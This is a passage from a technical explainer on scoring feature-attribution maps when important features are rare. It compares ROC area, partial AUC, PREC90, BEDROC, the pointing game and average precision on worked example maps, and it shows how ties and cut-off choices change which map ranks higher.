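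Balanced accuracy barely penalizes false alarms when unimportant features far outnumber important ones. In the running example, one extra hit makes up for 99 extra false alarms. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with the same prevalence of 1%, in which a screening model finds 80 of the 100 positive cases among 10,000. The model's balanced accuracy is 0.875, against 0.5 for a rule that always answers "negative". But those figures imply nearly 500 false alarms, so only about 14% of the cases it flags are positive. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early oesophageal cancer, warns that balanced accuracy can overestimate a system's usefulness for this reason.

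F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. It leaves out correct rejections, so adding a thousand unmarked background pixels doesn't change it. IoU leaves them out too, and since it equals F1/(2 − F1), the two always rank maps in the same order. Gilbert proposed IoU for Finley's forecasts, which scored 0.228, but he was dissatisfied with it because it depends on how common the event is. Marking every feature gives an F1 of 0.02 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.40 at a prevalence of 25%, so F1 scores from datasets with different prevalences aren't directly comparable.

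MCC is the ordinary correlation between the marks and the labels, both coded as ones and zeros. It is about 0 for random marks and 1 for perfect ones. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) explains it as the geometric mean of two differences. One is H − F, and the other is precision minus the share of unmarked features that are important. For Map C these are 0.5 and 0.995, which gives 0.71. A map with many false alarms has low precision, so a high hit rate alone can't give it a high MCC. MCC is undefined for a blank map, so an evaluator who drops undefined values from an average doesn't penalize maps that found nothing.

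Reporting d-prime with c separates the map's quality from the evaluator's strictness, but with only ten important features, the d-prime values for the blank map and Map A are artefacts. The usual replacement for rates of zero turns a hit rate of 0/10 into 0.05 and a false alarm rate of 0/990 into about 0.0005. The blank map therefore appears to discriminate only because the two groups differ in size. Reports of d-prime for such small sets should include the raw counts. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of guidelines from a panel of 73 experts, recommends reporting the full table of counts whenever there is a decision threshold.

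None of these scores removes the dependence on the cut-off. Marking thirty features instead of ten reverses the order of Maps A and B on every one of them:

| Score | A, top ten | B, top ten | A, top thirty | B, top thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.495 | 0.899 | 0.990 | 0.889 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| IoU | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| MCC | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

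Each verdict is correct at its own cut-off. A reader who checks ten features learns more from Map B, but one who checks thirty finds all the important features with Map A.

### Sensitivity and bias for recommender explanations

Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, apply the idea of separate sensitivity and bias measures to recommender systems. These systems often explain a suggestion by naming a feature, as in "this film has a director you may like". Such an explanation makes one claim about the film and another about the user. Son and Bolton classify each claim as a hit, miss, false alarm or correct rejection, then combine the two outcomes. If only one claim is right, their restrictive version counts the error and their permissive version counts the success. In place of d-prime and c they use two measures that don't assume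 normal curves:

$$A' = 0.5 + \frac{(H-F)(1+H-F)}{4H(1-F)}, \qquad B''_D = \frac{(1-H)(1-F) - HF}{(1-H)(1-F) + HF}$$

Son and Bolton tested these measures on film recommendations, with 30 film-feature pairs at each of four quality levels. The restrictive sensitivity A′ was 0.53 for random features, about 0.87 when only one of the two claims was reliable, and 0.97 when both were. The permissive A′ was about 0.92 with one reliable claim and 0.98 with two. Son and Bolton prefer the restrictive version because it separates these cases more clearly. They did not vary the criterion, so the experiment doesn't show whether A′ stays stable when only the bias changes.

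These measures would need care when few features are important. The formula for A′ above applies when H is at least F. When H is less than F, Son and Bolton swap the two rates but still add the result to 0.5, whereas the usual version subtracts it. Map A, which has no hits in its top ten, would then score 0.75 instead of 0.25. The bias measure is hardly informative because it is 0.98 or higher for all three maps.

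### Errors and correlations over the whole map

Some scores avoid a threshold by comparing the raw map with the labels, coded as 1 for important features and 0 for the rest. xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions* includes mean squared error and mean absolute error among its options and advises rescaling maps to between 0 and 1 first. Mean squared error splits into the same two parts as accuracy:

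$$\text{MSE} = \pi \cdot (\text{mean squared error on important features}) + (1-\pi) \cdot (\text{mean squared error on the rest})$$

When few features are important, mean squared error mostly measures how close the scores of the unimportant features are to zero. A blank map is wrong by 1 on ten features and has an error of 0.010. A map that scores every important feature 1 and spreads the unimportant ones evenly from 0 to 0.4 ranks the features perfectly, but its error is 0.053, over five times as large. A map with a single score of 1, on an unimportant feature, and zeros everywhere else has an error of only 0.011.

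Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, but the many unimportant features still dominate the result. Spearman's correlation can't come near 1 here, because the labels are binary and 990 features share the same one. For a map without ties, its maximum is about √(3π(1 − π)), which is 0.17 at a prevalence π of 1% and 0.75 at 25%. Map A scores 0.165 and Map B 0.138, so both look poor if the reader assumes the maximum is 1.

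The problem is worse if the reference is a full ranking, such as another method's map. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of feature pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share that they order differently. Of the 499,500 pairs in the running example, 98% consist of two unimportant features. If a map moved the ten important features from the top of the reference ranking to the bottom but kept the order within each group, its correlation would still be 0.96. A map that ranked those ten correctly at the top and shuffled the rest would average 0.02.

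## The ROC curve and the area under it

Whether Map A or Map B scored higher depended on how many features the evaluator marked. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve removes this dependence by using every threshold. It plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls, and the area under the curve summarizes the plot in one number.

### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve, sort the features from highest to lowest score and start with a threshold above them all, where both rates are zero. Then lower the threshold past one feature at a time. Passing an important feature raises the hit rate, so the curve moves up. Passing an unimportant feature raises the false alarm rate, so the curve moves right. The seven-word sentence from the first section, with its invented scores, gives these points:

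| Word passed | Important? | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 | 0 |
| She | yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| heart | no | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Aunt | yes | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| her | yes | 1 | 1/4 |
| touches | no | 1 | 1/2 |
| of | no | 1 | 3/4 |
| the | no | 1 | 1 |

Each unimportant word adds a column to the area, 1/4 wide and as tall as the hit rate at that point. The column for "heart" is 1/3 tall, because "She" is the only important word ranked above it. The other three columns are 1 tall, so the area is (1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.83.

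If a map ranks every important feature first, its curve goes straight up and then straight across, and the area is 1. A random ranking gives a curve near the diagonal and an area of about 0.5. If every important feature comes last, the area is 0.

### The area as a probability

Each column's height is the share of important features that outrank one particular unimportant feature. The columns are equally wide, so the area is the average of these shares. This average is the proportion of pairs of one important and one unimportant feature that are ordered correctly, which is also the chance that a random important feature outranks a random unimportant one. The sentence has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and two are in the wrong order because the unimportant "heart" outranks the important "Aunt" and "her". The area is therefore 10/12, which is again 0.83.

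When several features have the same score, the threshold passes all of them at once and the curve jumps diagonally. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) joins the two ends of the jump with a straight line. If the tied group has a important and b unimportant features, the line cuts in half the rectangle that ab correctly ordered pairs would have filled, so each tied pair counts as half. For n₁ important and n₀ unimportant features, Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, give a formula equivalent to

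$$\text{area} = \frac{\text{correctly ordered pairs} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_1 n_0}$$

There is no need to compare every pair. Number the features from the lowest score upwards, give tied features their average rank, and let R be the sum of the important features' ranks. Then

$$\text{area} = \frac{R - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}$$

The numerator is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits this link to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil. In Map A, the important features rank 971st to 980th from the bottom, and these ranks add up to 9,755. Subtracting 55 leaves 9,700, and dividing by the 9,900 pairs gives 0.980.

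The same result holds when the scores follow continuous curves. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves it in a few lines. Let H(t) be the hit rate at threshold t, and f₀ the density of the unimportant features' scores. Summing the columns becomes

$$\text{area} = \int H(t)\, f_0(t)\, dt = P(S_1 > S_0)$$

Here S₁ is the score of a random important feature and S₀ the score of a random unimportant one. H(t) is the chance that S₁ exceeds t, and the integral averages this chance over the values that S₀ can take.

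This gives a direct link to d-prime. If both curves are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the difference S₁ − S₀ is also normal, with mean d′ and variance 2. The area is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{area} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the standard normal curve into a proportion. A d-prime of 0 gives an area of 0.5, and values of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Prevalence doesn't change these areas, though it does change precision. For the height example, where the two standard deviations differ slightly, Beam gives an area of 0.906, so a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 91% of the time.

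### Why Map A comes first

The three maps have these curves and areas:

| Map | Path of the curve from the bottom left | Correct pairs | Tied pairs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right to 0.02, up to 1, right to the end | 9,700 | 0 | 0.980 |
| B | up to 0.8, right to 0.5, up to 1, right to the end | 8,910 | 0 | 0.900 |
| C | up to 0.5, then a straight line to the top right corner | 4,950 | 4,950 | 0.750 |

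Map A has the largest area even though its first twenty features are all unimportant. Each of its ten important features ranks below only those 20 of the 990 unimportant ones, which makes 200 misordered pairs. In Map B, eight important features rank above every unimportant one, but the other two each rank below 495 unimportant ones, which makes 990 misordered pairs.

Every misordered pair lowers the area by 1/9,900, wherever it occurs in the ranking. Beam makes this point about swapping two neighbours, but it also holds for longer moves. Raising an important feature from rank 21 to rank 1 in Map A adds 0.002 to the area. Raising one from rank 504 to rank 484 in Map B adds the same amount, but someone who reads only the top of the list would never notice. Map A's larger area is justified if the aim is to find all ten important features, since that takes 30 checks with Map A and 505 with Map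 B.

### Why a sparse map loses

Map C has the smallest area, even though it makes no false alarms, because it gives five important features a score of zero. These tie with all 990 unimportant features, so each counts for half credit. A map that gives positive scores to a share H of the important features and zero to everything else has an area of (1 + H)/2. A map that ranked 247 unimportant features above all ten important ones would have an area of 0.751, slightly larger than Map C's.

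When a map contains only two values, the area equals balanced accuracy. One of the methods Matuszek and colleagues tested, SubgraphX, selects a group of atoms instead of scoring each one. They gave the selected atoms a score of 1 and the rest 0, so the area measures performance at a single cut-off.

Because of the penalty, blurring a map can also raise its area. If Map C is smoothed so that its five missed features and 45 unimportant neighbours get small positive scores, the area rises from 0.75 to 0.977, even if the five rank below all 45. The smoothing adds no information about the model, only the assumption that important features lie close together. If the classifier used only the five features that Map C found, the original map was the better explanation.

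Some programs treat ties differently. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) describes an "optimistic" rule that gives tied pairs full credit and a "pessimistic" rule that gives them none. Map C would score 1.0 under the first and 0.5 under the second. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), on credit ratings, shows that with full credit for ties, a score with no predictive power can have an area above 0.5. A blank map, where every pair is tied, would have an area of 1 with full credit and 0.5 with half credit.

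### Advantages of the area

The area can be computed without choosing a threshold. One of its key properties, according to Gneiting and Walz, is that it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Dividing a map's scores by ten therefore does not change its area, although it did change its accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Haab and colleagues chose the area for attention weights because they wanted to know only whether some threshold separated important items from unimportant ones.

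The area under the ROC curve has a chance level of 0.5 at any prevalence, because a random ranking is equally likely to place an important feature above or below an unimportant one. This is an average, and a single random ranking can score far from 0.5 when only ten features are important.

The area is independent of prevalence only if the unimportant features keep the same distribution of scores. Adding easy ones raises the area. If 9,000 background features that all score below the important ones are added to Map A's input, the same twenty false alarms are among 9,990 unimportant features, and the area rises from 0.980 to 0.998. If the input had only 30 unimportant features and twenty of them ranked above the important ones, the area would be 0.33. Using photographs with wider margins can therefore raise the areas measured on an image benchmark.

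### What the area hides

The area does not show how many false alarms come before the first hit. A map with its ten important features at ranks 100 to 109 has an area of 0.900, the same as Map B, whose first eight features are all correct. Converting the area to d-prime doesn't help. Map A's area of 0.980 corresponds to a d-prime of about 2.9. With normal curves that far apart, only about two unimportant features would outrank a typical important one, but in Map A twenty do.

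The area is also the average hit rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Beam reports that critics object to this because most problems do not call for equal weights. With 990 unimportant features, half the weight falls on thresholds that let through at least 495 false alarms, which no reader of an attribution map would tolerate. One remedy is to compute a partial area, restricted to low false alarm rates. The same concern underlies the dispute over whether average precision should replace the ROC area.

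The area under the curve also doesn't depend on the margin between scores. A map that gives important features 0.51 and unimportant ones 0.50 has an area of 1, as does a map that gives them 0.9 and 0.01. Matuszek and colleagues discuss this limit for their hand-built molecule detectors. For one version of these networks, they prove that if a map has an area of 1, some threshold selects a group of atoms that is enough on its own for a positive answer and whose removal makes the answer negative. But finding that threshold requires the labels, which a user explaining an ordinary network doesn't have. With scores of 0.51 and 0.50, the user would have little reason to put the threshold between them.

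### Variants from eye-tracking research

Padding Map A shows how much the area depends on the choice of unimportant features. Researchers who predict where people look in photographs have dealt with this problem in detail. Their models return a saliency map with one score per pixel, and the important pixels are those where viewers' eyes came to rest, called fixations. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compares eight metrics on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. At four to six fixations per person, an image of several hundred thousand pixels has about 200 fixations, so prevalence is below 0.1%.

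They describe three versions of the ROC area. All three compute the hit rate in the same way, but they use different pixels for the false alarm rate:

| Version | Pixels that count as unimportant | Bias it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-Judd | every pixel without a fixation | none |
| AUC-Borji | a random sample from the whole image | none |
| Shuffled AUC | places where people looked in other images | preference for the centre |

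AUC-Judd is the ordinary area under the ROC curve, with every distinct score used as a threshold. It first adds a tiny random number to each pixel's score to break ties. On Map C, this would give 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 between runs. Counting each tie as half gives the same average without the randomness.

AUC-Borji approximates AUC-Judd. It draws as many random pixels as there are fixations, computes the area, and averages over 100 such draws. It also rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and moves the threshold in steps of 0.1, which makes the result depend on how the scores are spread. Suppose there are ten important features, one scoring 1 and the other nine 0.09, and every unimportant feature scores below 0.05. The ranking is perfect, but the area is only 0.55 because no threshold falls between 0 and 0.1. Bylinskii and colleagues report AUC-Judd instead,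 partly because of these coarse steps.

Shuffled AUC corrects for people's tendency to look at the middle of a photograph, which exists partly because photographers put their subject there. Because of this tendency, a blurred blob in the centre, identical for every image, had an ordinary AUC of 0.78, close to the 0.80 that Bylinskii and colleagues got by using one viewer's fixations to predict everyone else's. Shuffled AUC takes its unimportant pixels from fixations on ten other randomly chosen images. These also cluster in the middle, so the blob captures about as many of them as of the true fixations. The blob's score fell to 0.51 under shuffled AUC, while the single viewer's map scored 0.64.

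Shuffled AUC can overcorrect for centre bias. If the subject of a photograph is in the middle, the important and unimportant pixels come from the same region, and a correct map may score no better than chance. The metric suits comparisons in which maps should get no credit for reflecting where subjects usually appear, but it unfairly penalises a model meant to predict all viewing behaviour, including the habit of looking at the centre.

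Bylinskii and colleagues also found that false positives with low scores have little effect on the area. An unimportant feature lowers the area only if it ties with or outranks an important one. Suppose ten important features score 0.9 and the other 990 score zero. If 500 of those 990 rise to 0.3, the area is still 1, although the important features' share of the total attribution drops from 100% to about 6%. But low-scoring false positives do reduce the area when important features score even lower. In Map B, unimportant features in the upper half of the ranking reduce the area by 0.1 because two important features rank below them.

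False positives lower the area most when they have the highest scores, but even then the drop is small if few features are important. In the running example, one false alarm can misorder at most ten of the 9,900 pairs, which lowers the area by 0.001. Missed features lower the area far more. When Bylinskii and colleagues set a random half of the above-average pixels to zero in maps built from the viewers' own fixations, the average area fell from 0.92 to 0.77. The area started below 1 because people look at many different places, so no map can separate fixated from unfixated pixels perfectly.

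Attribution researchers have also used the ordinary area under the curve from this work. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) cite Bylinskii and colleagues for the ROC metric, but replace the fixations with regions that human annotators marked. They describe no correction for the centre bias, although labelled objects in photographs may well share it. They include a baseline that ignores the model, an edge detector that scores each pixel by how much its brightness differs from its eight neighbours. On photographs from the Open Images collection, the edge detector had an area of 0.606, compared with 0.505 for plain gradients and 0.557 for integrated gradients. An area of 0.6 on those images is therefore no evidence that a map reflects the classifier, even though it is above the chance level of 0.5.

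## Scores for the top of the ranking

Map A has the largest ROC area of the three example maps, but its first important feature is at rank 21. Many readers of an attribution map stop well before that. A doctor looks at the few brightest patches of a heat map, and explanations of text classifiers often list only the five or ten highest-scoring words. These readers need a score that depends only on the top of the ranking.

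### Top-k precision

Clark and colleagues take the k features with the highest absolute scores, set k to the size of the important set, and report the share of those k features that are important. The xaitimesynth package offers the same score under the name "relevance rank accuracy". With n₁ important features,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{k}, \qquad \text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{n_1}$$

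When k equals n₁, the two are equal. For every important feature ranked outside the top k, there is an unimportant one inside it, so there are as many false alarms as misses.

In the running example, k is 10. Map A scores 0 and Map B scores 0.8. Map C has five hits and five places left to fill from 995 tied features. Filling them at random gives an average score of 0.503, but a program that breaks ties by file order could return anything from 0.5 to 1.

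If k is set to the number of important pixels, a perfect map scores 1 at any prevalence. With 10 important pixels, for example, a perfect map would have a precision of only one third at k = 30 and a hit rate of only one half at k = 5. But k then comes from the labels, and someone reading the map of a new photograph doesn't know how many pixels are important. The score therefore applies to a reader who happens to stop after the right number of pixels.

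Clark and colleagues write that they designed this score to play down misses and emphasize false alarms, because a model may use only part of the important set. With k fixed in this way, the score can't do that, because misses and false alarms always come in equal numbers. In one of their tasks, each image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, both made of squares 8 pixels wide. The absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other, so they label both places as important in every image. Before blurring, 512 of the 4,096 pixels are therefore important. Suppose a classifier checks only the top left corner, and its map ranks the 256 pixels of the T first and all the others at random. The map describes the classifier perfectly but scores about 0.53.

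### Precision at a fixed specificity

Wilming and colleagues also wanted to be lenient towards misses when they chose PREC90, the precision at the lowest threshold that keeps specificity at 90% or more. They say that important features with low scores don't influence it.

When few features are important, this rule can do nearly the opposite. A specificity of 90% allows 99 false alarms among the 990 unimportant features, and "the lowest threshold", read literally, uses all 99. Even a perfect map then selects 99 unimportant features along with the ten important ones, for a precision of 10/109, or about 0.09. Map A has the same precision because its twenty leading false alarms fit within the 99 allowed. Map B has a precision of 8/107, or about 0.07, because two of its important features lie far below the threshold.

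For any map without ties, PREC90 is h/(h + 99), where h is the number of hits, so it ranks these maps by their hit rates. A false alarm lowers the score only if it helps push an important feature below the cut-off.

The cost of a miss depends on prevalence. These are the scores for 1,000 features without ties:

| Prevalence | False alarms let in | All important features found | Half of them found |
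|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 95 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Missing half the important features lowers the score by about a fifth when 25% of features are important, which is roughly the leniency Wilming and colleagues wanted. When only 1% are important, it lowers the score by nearly half.

Map C exceeds the ceiling because many of its scores are tied at zero. A threshold of zero would flag all 1,000 features, so the lowest permitted threshold is the map's smallest positive score. That threshold gives five hits, no false alarms and a PREC90 of 1, about eleven times the perfect map's score. PREC90 was meant to be lenient towards misses in this way, but the result depends on the zeros being exact. Adding tiny random numbers to break the ties would cut Map C's score to about 0.05.

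Whether this ceiling affects published values depends on which thresholds the program tries. One common tool is scikit-learn's *roc_curve*, a function that returns the points of a ROC curve with their thresholds. By default, it drops any threshold where the curve simply continues in a straight line, because dropping it changes neither the shape nor the area. The perfect map's curve rises to a corner after ten features and then runs straight to the end. The corner is therefore the lowest threshold left that satisfies the rule, and precision there is 1. The same definition can thus give two sets of scores:

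| Map | Every threshold allowed | Only the thresholds *roc_curve* keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.09 | 1 |
| A | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.07 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Maps A and B change places between the columns.

The wording of the definition favours the first column, but the reported results do not fit it well. Wilming and colleagues used images of 64 pixels in which the whole right half is unimportant. The literal rule would allow at least three false alarms, so no map without ties could score above 32/35, or 0.91. Yet they describe the best methods as approaching perfect performance on both the ROC area and PREC90 when the signal is strong. In a harder version of the task, with eight important pixels, the literal ceiling would be 8/13, or 0.62. They report that PREC90 fell markedly there for the methods that suppressors mislead, and attribute this to the greater overlap between signal and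 distractor. Under the literal rule, part of the fall would come from the lower ceiling. The separate evaluation script in their public code, braindatalab's *Scrutinizing XAI with linear ground-truth data* (2021), is the place to check how the thresholds are chosen before comparing the published values with these ceilings.

A higher specificity raises the ceiling. *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (Budding, Eitel and colleagues, 2021) used 99% for artificial brain scans of 140 by 192 pixels. Each scan contained two round lesions 10 pixels across, which together covered about 0.6% of the picture. The literal ceiling there is about 0.37, compared with 0.06 at a specificity of 90%. In the running example, 99% specificity allows nine false alarms. A perfect map then scores 10/19, or 0.53, and Map B scores 8/17, or 0.47. Map A scores 0 because the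 false alarms at the top of its ranking now count against it.

### The partial ROC area

A partial ROC area keeps the ROC curve but measures only its left end, up to a chosen false alarm rate f. Dividing by f turns the area into an average hit rate over that range:

$$\text{partial area} = \frac{1}{f}\int_0^f H \, dF$$

With f at 10%, the range covers 99 unimportant features, each of which adds one column. For Map A, the first 20 columns have no height and the other 79 have a height of 1, so the average is 79/99, or 0.798. For Map B, all 99 columns have a height of 0.8. The two maps are practically tied, but other limits separate them:

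| False alarm rates included | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| up to 5% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| up to 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| up to 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| all | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A 10% limit on the false-alarm rate is loose when few features are important. In a picture of 50,000 pixels with 500 important ones, it allows up to 4,950 false alarms, about ten times the number of important pixels. A 1% limit is much closer to what a reader of the top ten features would see.

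Unlike with PREC90, false alarms within the range lower the partial area if they come before an important feature, because each one adds a lower column. A perfect map also scores 1 at any prevalence. However, the values are not comparable with ordinary ROC areas. A random ranking has an average hit rate of f/2 over the range, so its partial area is about 0.05 with a limit of 10%. Some programs rescale the result so that a random ranking scores 0.5.

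### Early recognition in drug screening

Chemists searching for new drugs had a similar problem. In virtual screening, software ranks a large library of molecules by how likely each one is to act on a chosen protein, and a laboratory then tests the top-ranked ones. Few molecules are active, and an active one at rank 5,000 may never be tested. Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, call this the "early recognition" problem. They show that the average rank of the active molecules handles this problem as badly as the ROC area does.

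A common alternative was the enrichment factor, which is the precision at the front of the list divided by the prevalence. For the first 1% of the ranking, Map B has an enrichment factor of 0.8/0.01, or 80, and Map A has 0. Truchon and Bayly object that this measure does not depend on the order of items on either side of the cut-off. Top-k precision has the same fault. Map A would score 0 whether its important features were at ranks 11 to 20 or at ranks 991 to 1,000.

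Their own score has no sharp cut-off. It is called BEDROC, short for "Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of receiver operating characteristic", and it gives each important feature a weight that shrinks exponentially with its rank. For N features, with the important ones at ranks r₁, r₂ and so on,

$$S = \sum_i e^{-\alpha r_i / N}, \qquad \text{BEDROC} = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

S_max is the value of S when all important features come first, and S_min is its value when they all come last, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets how fast the weights fall with rank. With α = 20 and 1,000 features, an important feature at rank 1 has a weight of 0.98, one at rank 30 has 0.55, and one at rank 504 has 0.00004.

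In Map A, every important feature is 20 places lower than it would be in a perfect map, which multiplies each weight by e^(−0.4), or 0.67. The score is therefore 0.67. Map B scores 0.82, almost all of it from its first eight features. Changing α can reverse their order:

| α | Ranks that carry 80% of the total weight | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 317 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
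| 20 | 1 to 80 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1 to 16 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The values for Map C are averages over random orders of its tied features.

BEDROC thus requires choosing α instead of a cut-off. α is harder to explain to a reader, but moving a feature by one rank never changes the score abruptly, as it can with a cut-off. A large α makes the score depend on the positions of very few features, so it varies more from one input to the next.

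Truchon and Bayly also warn of "saturation effects", which arise when the important features don't all fit in the part of the ranking that carries most of the weight. Suppose 250 of 1,000 features are important, and a map places 80 of them first and the other 170 last. With α at 20, the map still scores about 0.80. BEDROC therefore works best when few features are important. Truchon and Bayly developed it for molecules but point out that it applies to any ranked list in which a few items belong at the front. An attribution map with ten important features out of a thousand is such a list.

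### The pointing game

When k is 1, the score depends only on whether the highest-scored feature is important. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Bargal and colleagues, 2016) introduced this test as the "pointing game" for photographs of crowded scenes. A map for "dog" counts as a hit if its highest point lies on any of the labelled dogs, and as a miss otherwise. A method's score is its share of hits over many maps. Zhang and colleagues argue that the game compares different kinds of map fairly because it requires little processing of the scores.

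Map A is a miss, and Maps B and C are hits. A map with one important feature at rank 1 and the other nine at the bottom is also a hit. The result for a single map in this game provides very little information, because one stray pixel can decide it.

Small choices in preparing the map can also move its highest point. For gradient maps, Zhang and colleagues used the largest absolute value across the three colour channels, and report that the mean gave worse results. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes*, averaged the positions of pixels that shared the maximum, which could happen because their method's scores were capped at 1. If a map is equally high on two dogs, the average may fall on the grass between them, and the map then counts as a miss even though every maximum was on a dog.

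Some versions allow a margin of error. *There and Back Again* (2020) counts a hit if the highest point lies within 15 pixels of the labelled object. This makes the target about 1.7 times as large for an object 100 pixels square, and about 14 times as large for one 10 pixels square. The margin can therefore make the game far easier when few pixels are important.

Other researchers found the original pointing game too forgiving and extended it to more than one point. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses this version. Every pixel above a threshold counts as a hit if it lies inside the object's box and as a miss otherwise. The share of hits is the precision, which again depends on the threshold, so the paper reports it at a range of thresholds.

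### Choosing the cut-off before seeing the results

Every score in this section has a setting that can change which map does better. For example, Map B has more hits than Map A for any k up to 27, they tie at 28, and Map A has more from 29 to 504. An evaluator who tries several values of k and reports only one could therefore favour either map, even if every calculation is correct.

It is best to choose k based on how people will use the maps. If a program shows its users ten words, k should be 10 for every text, even if some texts have only three important words. If an inspector has time to check 30 places on a photograph, k should be 30. When no particular use is known, the number of important features in each input is a reasonable default, because a perfect map can then score 1 on every input.

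For precision at a fixed specificity, the evaluator can work backwards from the ceiling. For a perfect map without ties to reach a precision of c at prevalence π, the false alarm rate can be at most

$$F = \frac{\pi(1-c)}{(1-\pi)c}$$

With π at 1% and c at 0.9, the false-alarm rate is about 0.1%, or one false alarm among the 990 unimportant features, so the specificity would have to be about 99.9% rather than 90%. Similarly, limiting the partial area to false-alarm rates up to about π keeps the number of unimportant features in the range close to the number of important ones.

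If neither the use nor the prevalence determines which setting to choose, the evaluator can try several on a separate batch of inputs and choose one before scoring the rest. The rule for ties needs to be chosen at the same time, since it alone can change Map C's top-k precision from 0.5 to 1. When readers will look at different numbers of features, it is better to choose two or three cut-offs in advance and report the results for all of them, even if the best map differs between cut-offs.

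## Average precision and whether it should replace the ROC area

Top-k precision, the partial ROC area and BEDROC all concentrate on the top of the ranking, but each has a setting that can change which map scores higher. Average precision has no such setting and still gives the top ranks most of the weight. It comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines and similar systems, where researchers use it much more than the ROC area, according to *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013). Machine learning researchers often recommend it over the ROC area when positive cases are rare, as important features are in most attribution maps, but they disagree about whether rarity justifies the switch.

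### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate, also known as recall, as the threshold falls. The seven-word sentence from the first section gives these points:

| Word passed | Important? | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | yes | 1/3 | 1 |
| heart | no | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Aunt | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| her | yes | 1 | 3/4 |
| touches | no | 1 | 3/5 |
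| of | no | 1 | 3/6 |
| the | no | 1 | 3/7 |

An unimportant word lowers precision and leaves the hit rate alone. An important word raises the hit rate, and it raises precision too unless precision is already 1. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the important words, here (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.81. In general, if the n₁ important features have ranks r₁, r₂ and so on from the top down,

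$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

For Map A, the ten fractions run from 1/21 to 10/30, and their mean is 0.206. For Map B, the first eight are all 1 and the last two are 9/504 and 10/505, so the mean is 0.804. The order is reversed for ROC area, which is 0.980 for Map A and 0.900 for Map B.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that one ROC curve lies on or above another everywhere if and only if the same is true of the two precision-recall curves. The two scores can therefore rank two maps without ties differently only if the maps' curves cross, as the ROC curves of Maps A and B do at a false alarm rate of about 2%. In a more extreme example from Davis and Goadrich, with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones, one ranking has a ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while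 the other has 0.875 and 0.038. If the curves don't cross, the choice of score matters much less because both favour the same map.

### Ties and the straight-line error

The formula above needs a rank for every important feature, but half of Map C's important features are tied at zero and have no rank. A threshold at the map's lowest positive score gives a hit rate of 0.5 and a precision of 1. The only lower threshold is zero, which flags all 1,000 features and gives a hit rate of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The average precision therefore depends on how the program joins these two points.

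Average precision joins them with a step. Each rise in the hit rate counts at the precision reached after the rise:

$$\text{average precision} = \sum_k (H_k - H_{k-1})\,P_k = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.505$$

Here H and P are the hit rate and precision at each distinct threshold. A program that instead connects the points with straight lines returns about 0.753.

The straight line is right for a ROC curve but wrong here. The tied group has 198 unimportant features for every important one, so a sixth hit should bring about 198 false alarms with it. Precision would then be 6/204, or 3%, but on the straight line it is still 80%. Davis and Goadrich recommend interpolating the counts of hits and false alarms, and then computing precision from those counts. Even this leaves some room for choice:

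| How the program joins the two points | Score for Map C |
|---|---|
| A step | 0.505 |
| A smooth curve computed from interpolated counts | 0.516 |
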